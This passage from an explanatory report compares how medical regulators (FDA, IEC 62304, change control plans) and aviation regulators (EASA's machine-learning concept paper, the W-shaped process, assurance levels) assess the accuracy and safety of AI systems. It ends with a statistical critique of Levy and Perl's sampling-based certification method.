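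### When the company changes the model

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, using the referrals that doctors found too cautious. The agreement also provides for the company to feed clinical outcomes back into training. These changes may well improve the software, but the result is a different system from the one the doctors reviewed. The earlier error-free cases therefore no longer count in full towards the 250, just as they wouldn't after a repair to an ordinary program.

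The reviewed cases also stop being a good test once the company has tuned the software on them, just as test images do when a team uses them to choose a model. The company would need to test the software on new cases and count dangerous approvals separately from unnecessary referrals, because a version that approved everything would make no unnecessary referrals.

Neither the agreement's count of patients nor the revised rule's count of prescriptions is tied to one version of the software. TechTarget reports a related warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford University health policy researcher on Utah's list of advisers. She wrote in a commentary that after a health system adopts an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

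Running old cases through each new version is an easy first check and can reveal obvious faults. It works less well for conversations than for scans because the new version may ask questions whose answers aren't in the stored record. Testers then have to use people or another program to play the patient, and these simulated patients may not closely resemble real ones. The drug list and the dose check need no new proof as long as the program that applies them stays the same. The most direct evidence about the model's judgement comes from another period in which doctors review each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

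## What medical and aviation regulators require

Utah waived its own rules for the Doctronic pilot, but a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI medical device across the United States. In Europe, a company needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to put AI into an aircraft. The FDA accepts a measured error rate as the main evidence for a learned model. Aviation authorities built their system around written requirements, and EASA is still working out how learned models can fit into it.

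### Two meanings of validation

The FDA's current quality rules took effect on 2 February 2026. They adopt ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, and its accompanying definitions. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a device meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The manufacturer must document the acceptance criteria for both and, where appropriate, a statistical method with a reason for the sample size.

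Aircraft developers use "verification" and "validation" differently from the FDA. In ARP4754, the usual guidelines for developing aircraft systems, validation means establishing that the requirements are correct and complete, while verification means establishing that the system meets them. Aircraft developers ideally validate the requirements before anyone builds the product, whereas medical device makers validate the finished product. To validate a sepsis alert in the FDA's sense, a developer would test whether it finds sepsis in real patients. Validation in the aviation sense would mean checking beforehand whether "alert when the score reaches the threshold" is the right requirement.

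### The FDA's rules for AI devices

Most makers of medical software follow IEC 62304, a standard for the development process that the FDA recognises. It classifies software by the worst harm a failure could cause, after allowing for protections outside the software. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B can cause a minor injury, and class C can cause serious injury or death. The higher classes need more detailed design records and testing. The manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and works out the consequences, but the standard doesn't require a failure rate. Other rules cover validation of the finished device, so a company could comply fully with IEC 62304 and still train a sepsis model on the wrong labels.

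In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from development data, report results with confidence intervals, and show how the model performs in different patient groups. It also warns that AI developers often say "validation" when they mean tuning a model. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even in its final form.

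The general rules set no minimum accuracy, but the rules for some types of device set one as a statistical bound. The maker of a glucose sensor that feeds an insulin pump has to compare the sensor's readings with blood tests. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the lower 95% confidence limit on the share within 15 mg/dL of the true value must exceed 85%. A sensor can meet this rule and still be off by more than 15 mg/dL in more than one low reading in ten, which weakens the insulin guard that allowed for errors of up to 15 mg/dL.

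Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve some future changes to a device in advance. The request, called a predetermined change control plan, describes the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. With an approved plan, a company could retrain its model every year on new patient data and release each version that passed the agreed tests, without another submission.

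Retraining is a random search, and the tests have to allow for that. Suppose a version that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing. If the company trains and tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A sound plan therefore requires the company to choose one version before the final test.

### Clinical evidence and recalls

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually doesn't require a clinical trial. In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, Gail Henderson and their colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had evidence from a randomised trial. Some manufacturers may have given the FDA data they never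 published, but hospitals can't use unpublished data to choose a product.

A 2025 study by Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and their colleagues linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. This fits the idea that patient testing would have caught some faults before sale, but doesn't prove it. A recall covers the whole device, so the fault may lie in a scanner's hardware or non-AI software. Large companies may also issue more recalls because they sell more units and monitor them more closely.

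The absence of a recall is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because somebody has to notice the errors first. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before the Michigan team measured how many cases it missed.

### Aviation's failure rates

For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance links a failure's severity to its highest acceptable probability per flight hour. Severity also determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work, with Level A the strictest. The last column shows what EASA would initially accept, according to its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Supervised models learn from examples with known answers, and unsupervised models learn from examples without them.

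| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Machine learning accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | None |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | None |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Supervised |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload, discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | Supervised and unsupervised |

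EASA attributes the limit to a lack of experience and agreed methods for the most critical systems. The limit also happens to restrict learned models to systems whose required failure rates are practical to test. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or four months with 100 copies running. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ would take the same 100 copies 34 years. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so for now the limit would probably rule out using a neural network to issue these advisories.

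The probabilities apply to failures of an aircraft's functions, and EASA states that the industry does not quantify the reliability of software. For ordinary flight software, engineers calculate how often the hardware and input signals will fail, and rely on a strict development process to keep programming errors rare enough. This avoids the testing problem that Butler and Finelli described.

### The V-shaped process

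Engineers draw this development process as a V. They work down the left side, turning the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system, then for each program, and finally into code. They then work up the right side, testing the code, the program and the system against the requirements at the same level on the left. They also trace every requirement down to the code and all code back to a requirement, which exposes functions that no requirement calls for.

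The process depends on the top-level requirements being correct. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software on each plane repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements stated, so verification alone could not have caught the fault. Validation, which in aviation means checking that the requirements are correct and complete, should have caught it.

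An engineer can require a camera system to find a runway three kilometres away in daylight, but can't write a requirement for each weight in its neural network. Level A also requires tests to exercise every decision in the code, a standard check that loses its value for neural networks. Conventional software may contain thousands of decisions, but a neural network's program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few test images can exercise all of it and reveal almost nothing about its errors.

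### EASA's W-shaped extension

EASA keeps the requirements for the whole system and adds a second V for the learned part, making a W. In the first V, developers turn the requirements into data requirements, collect the data, train the model and test it. In the second, they convert the trained model into a program for the aircraft's computer and test it again there. They have to describe the conditions the model must handle, such as ranges of brightness and weather, and show that the data represent them. In flight, a monitor should detect inputs outside those conditions.

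Several of EASA's objectives address the hazards of a random search. Developers must show that the training process is reproducible and analyse how much the trained model changes when the data change. EASA suggests they also consider the random starting weights. They must test the model on separate data, and if the test results lead them to change the model, they may need a new test set. These requirements guard against the false gain from picking the best of twenty models. After converting the model, developers must check whether different hardware or mathematical software has altered its behaviour, which covers the rounding problem in the collision-avoidance networks.

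EASA also asks for requirements-based verification, in which developers test the trained model against each requirement it can meet on its own and confirm that the tests cover them all. They also test difficult cases, such as snow and fog, and inputs designed to mislead the model. EASA considers mathematical proof promising, though so far limited to small regions around particular inputs. EASA doesn't demand a correct answer for every input, so Christensen and colleagues went further than this objective requires when they tested the Safety Nets at every grid point.

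The objective on generalisation is harder to meet. Developers have to estimate the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. They then need an upper limit on this gap. EASA gives a classical formula as an example:

gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how flexible the model is. For a logistic regression with five inputs, d is 6. With 5,000 patients and δ at 5%, the formula shows only that the gap is at most 9.7 percentage points. If d is 13,000, roughly the number of weights in an early ACAS Xu network, limiting the gap to one percentage point requires about 1.6 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks.

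EASA also allows a limit on the model's error rate that is calculated from test data and doesn't depend on the model's flexibility. Hoeffding's inequality, a common formula for this, gives a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence from about 15,000 independent test cases. When a safety assessment needs numbers, developers can use the measured error rate plus a margin as the probability that the model fails. EASA thus asks for a measured failure rate for learned software, which it has never done for ordinary software.

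In a conference paper, EASA (2026) makes an exception for AI tools that organisations use in their work, such as software that helps to design a part. The tool itself may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. Hospitals take much the same approach to the search that produces a radiotherapy plan, checking its output by recalculating the dose.

### Proposed Issue 03 and the unfinished standard

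EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments open until 12 August. The 2024 version covered AI that assists people or works alongside them while they can override it. The new draft adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step if a company shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, though never for catastrophic failures. The 2024 paper had ruled out any reduction for the learned parts of a system. Neither version of the concept paper is binding. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is also moving towards separate requirements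 for different areas of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has instead started with individual applications and sets conditions for each.

EASA leaves many of the detailed methods to an unfinished industry standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, have worked on it together since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

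### Why the two regimes differ

Medicine tolerates much higher error rates than aviation does because illness is already dangerous. Even a sepsis alert that misses many cases may help some patients, so the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. Aviation authorities set a limit for each type of failure, and EASA wants an AI system to be no riskier than the conventional system it replaces. Lowering the assurance level for a system that saves lives would bring aviation closer to medicine's approach.

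The two fields also differ in what developers can specify. Developers can check a collision-avoidance network against a table of correct advisories, but no such table exists for a sepsis alert, so the FDA has little choice but to rely on patient outcomes.

Medical outcomes are common enough to count in a trial, but mid-air collisions are so rare that no trial could show that a new system prevents them. Aviation therefore has to rely on simulation, data on near misses, and checks made before the first flight.

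Regulators in both fields also consider whether a person can catch the software's errors before they cause harm. US law exempts some software from the medical device rules if it only advises clinicians and they can review the basis of its advice for themselves. EASA classifies AI by who makes the decision and whether a person can override it. How well human oversight works depends on how attentive the person is and what information they have.

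### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their life (Article 15), but it gives no failure rates. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by adding a backup. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through aviation law, and EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose on 10 November 2025.

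### Does machine learning break the V?

Some safety engineers doubt that an extra V can fix the process. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote paper, reports Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-shaped process because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Companies often buy parts from several suppliers and rely on a precise specification for each. But the supplier of a pedestrian detector can promise only an error rate, which may change in another city.

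Shaw agrees that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the firm assurances that safety engineering needs. She adds that much of what engineers know never reaches the training data because nobody writes it down. Developers who describe a program to an AI in plain language also skip checking that the specification expresses what people need. Her example, from Nancy Leveson, is a computer-controlled chemical reactor that had to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged after a fault. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the term to mean the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

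That reactor ran on ordinary software, so the example shows a weakness that the V-shaped process already had. "Probabilistic" also describes a trained network imprecisely, because the network is a fixed function once its weights are frozen. Koopman's argument is stronger if it refers to the missing chain of requirements between the system and the weights. EASA accepts this gap, so its W-shaped process uses data and statistics at the lower levels. Whether that evidence is good enough for the most critical functions is still disputed, and EASA's refusal to accept learned models at levels A and B suggests that it isn't yet.

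For assurance, Shaw wants engineers to record each important property's value, their confidence in it and the source of the evidence. A braking system's record might list a proved stopping distance with high confidence and a pedestrian detection rate with medium confidence, based on tests in three cities. The team could then decide which further checks were worth doing. Shaw leaves open how to compare methods and choose among them, and a label such as "medium" does not set a pass mark for regulators.

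### Certification by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to set that pass mark. They complain that the main AI laws and frameworks demand acceptable risk without stating how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, an authority would first publish the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that a system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then test the system with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the network's inputs and outputs. For a detector of pedestrians, the test would run as follows:

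1. Pick a random image that the network classifies correctly and create many randomly disturbed copies.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen threshold.
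5. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality.
6. Certify the network if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

The bell curve lets the method estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the wrong answers score 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure means a score above 0.50. A failure is then at least six standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about one in a billion on a bell curve. But among 1,000 copies, the highest score would typically be only about 0.36, so the shape of the curve beyond that point is a guess. If one disturbed copy in 10,000 made the network fail completely, a sample of 1,000 would miss the problem 90% of the time, and the calculated rate could be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow region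 of dangerous inputs and lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

They compared RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on small ACAS Xu networks. The estimates came within 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test on text with typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points, even though the scores didn't follow a bell curve. These results are good evidence that RoMA can estimate failure rates of a few per cent. They are little evidence that it can estimate a rate of one in a billion, since an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than that rate.

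The method also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed images, the calculation excludes those failures. The certificate would show that the network's correct answers are stable, but not how often the network is correct.

Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a figure taken from aviation. They divide this limit among causes of failure according to how often each occurs. If glare affects 1% of driving and the system fails in one in a million of those cases, glare alone contributes 10⁻⁸, ten times the total limit. The example contains no measured results. It also compares a limit per hour with a failure rate per image, although a camera takes thousands of images an hour.

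Even for a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per image, the safety margin in Hoeffding's inequality makes the test infeasible. At 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Counting failures directly would require about 4.6 billion images with no failures. That would take 77 minutes at the same speed, although someone would still have to collect and label the images. Levy and Perl describe the inequality as conservative but do not calculate how many images it would require here.

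The appeal to aviation is also weaker than it looks. Authorities apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to failure of the whole function and rely on backups, separate systems and a strict development process to meet it. They have never certified flight software by using sampling to show that it meets that limit.

A public limit could still be useful without the bell curve. A regulator could use the rule of three to set how many independent, representative trips a system must complete without a failure, and repeat the test after each major update. The FDA's rule for glucose sensors already works similarly. It specifies the error that matters, sets the share of readings that must stay within it, and requires enough data to support the claim.
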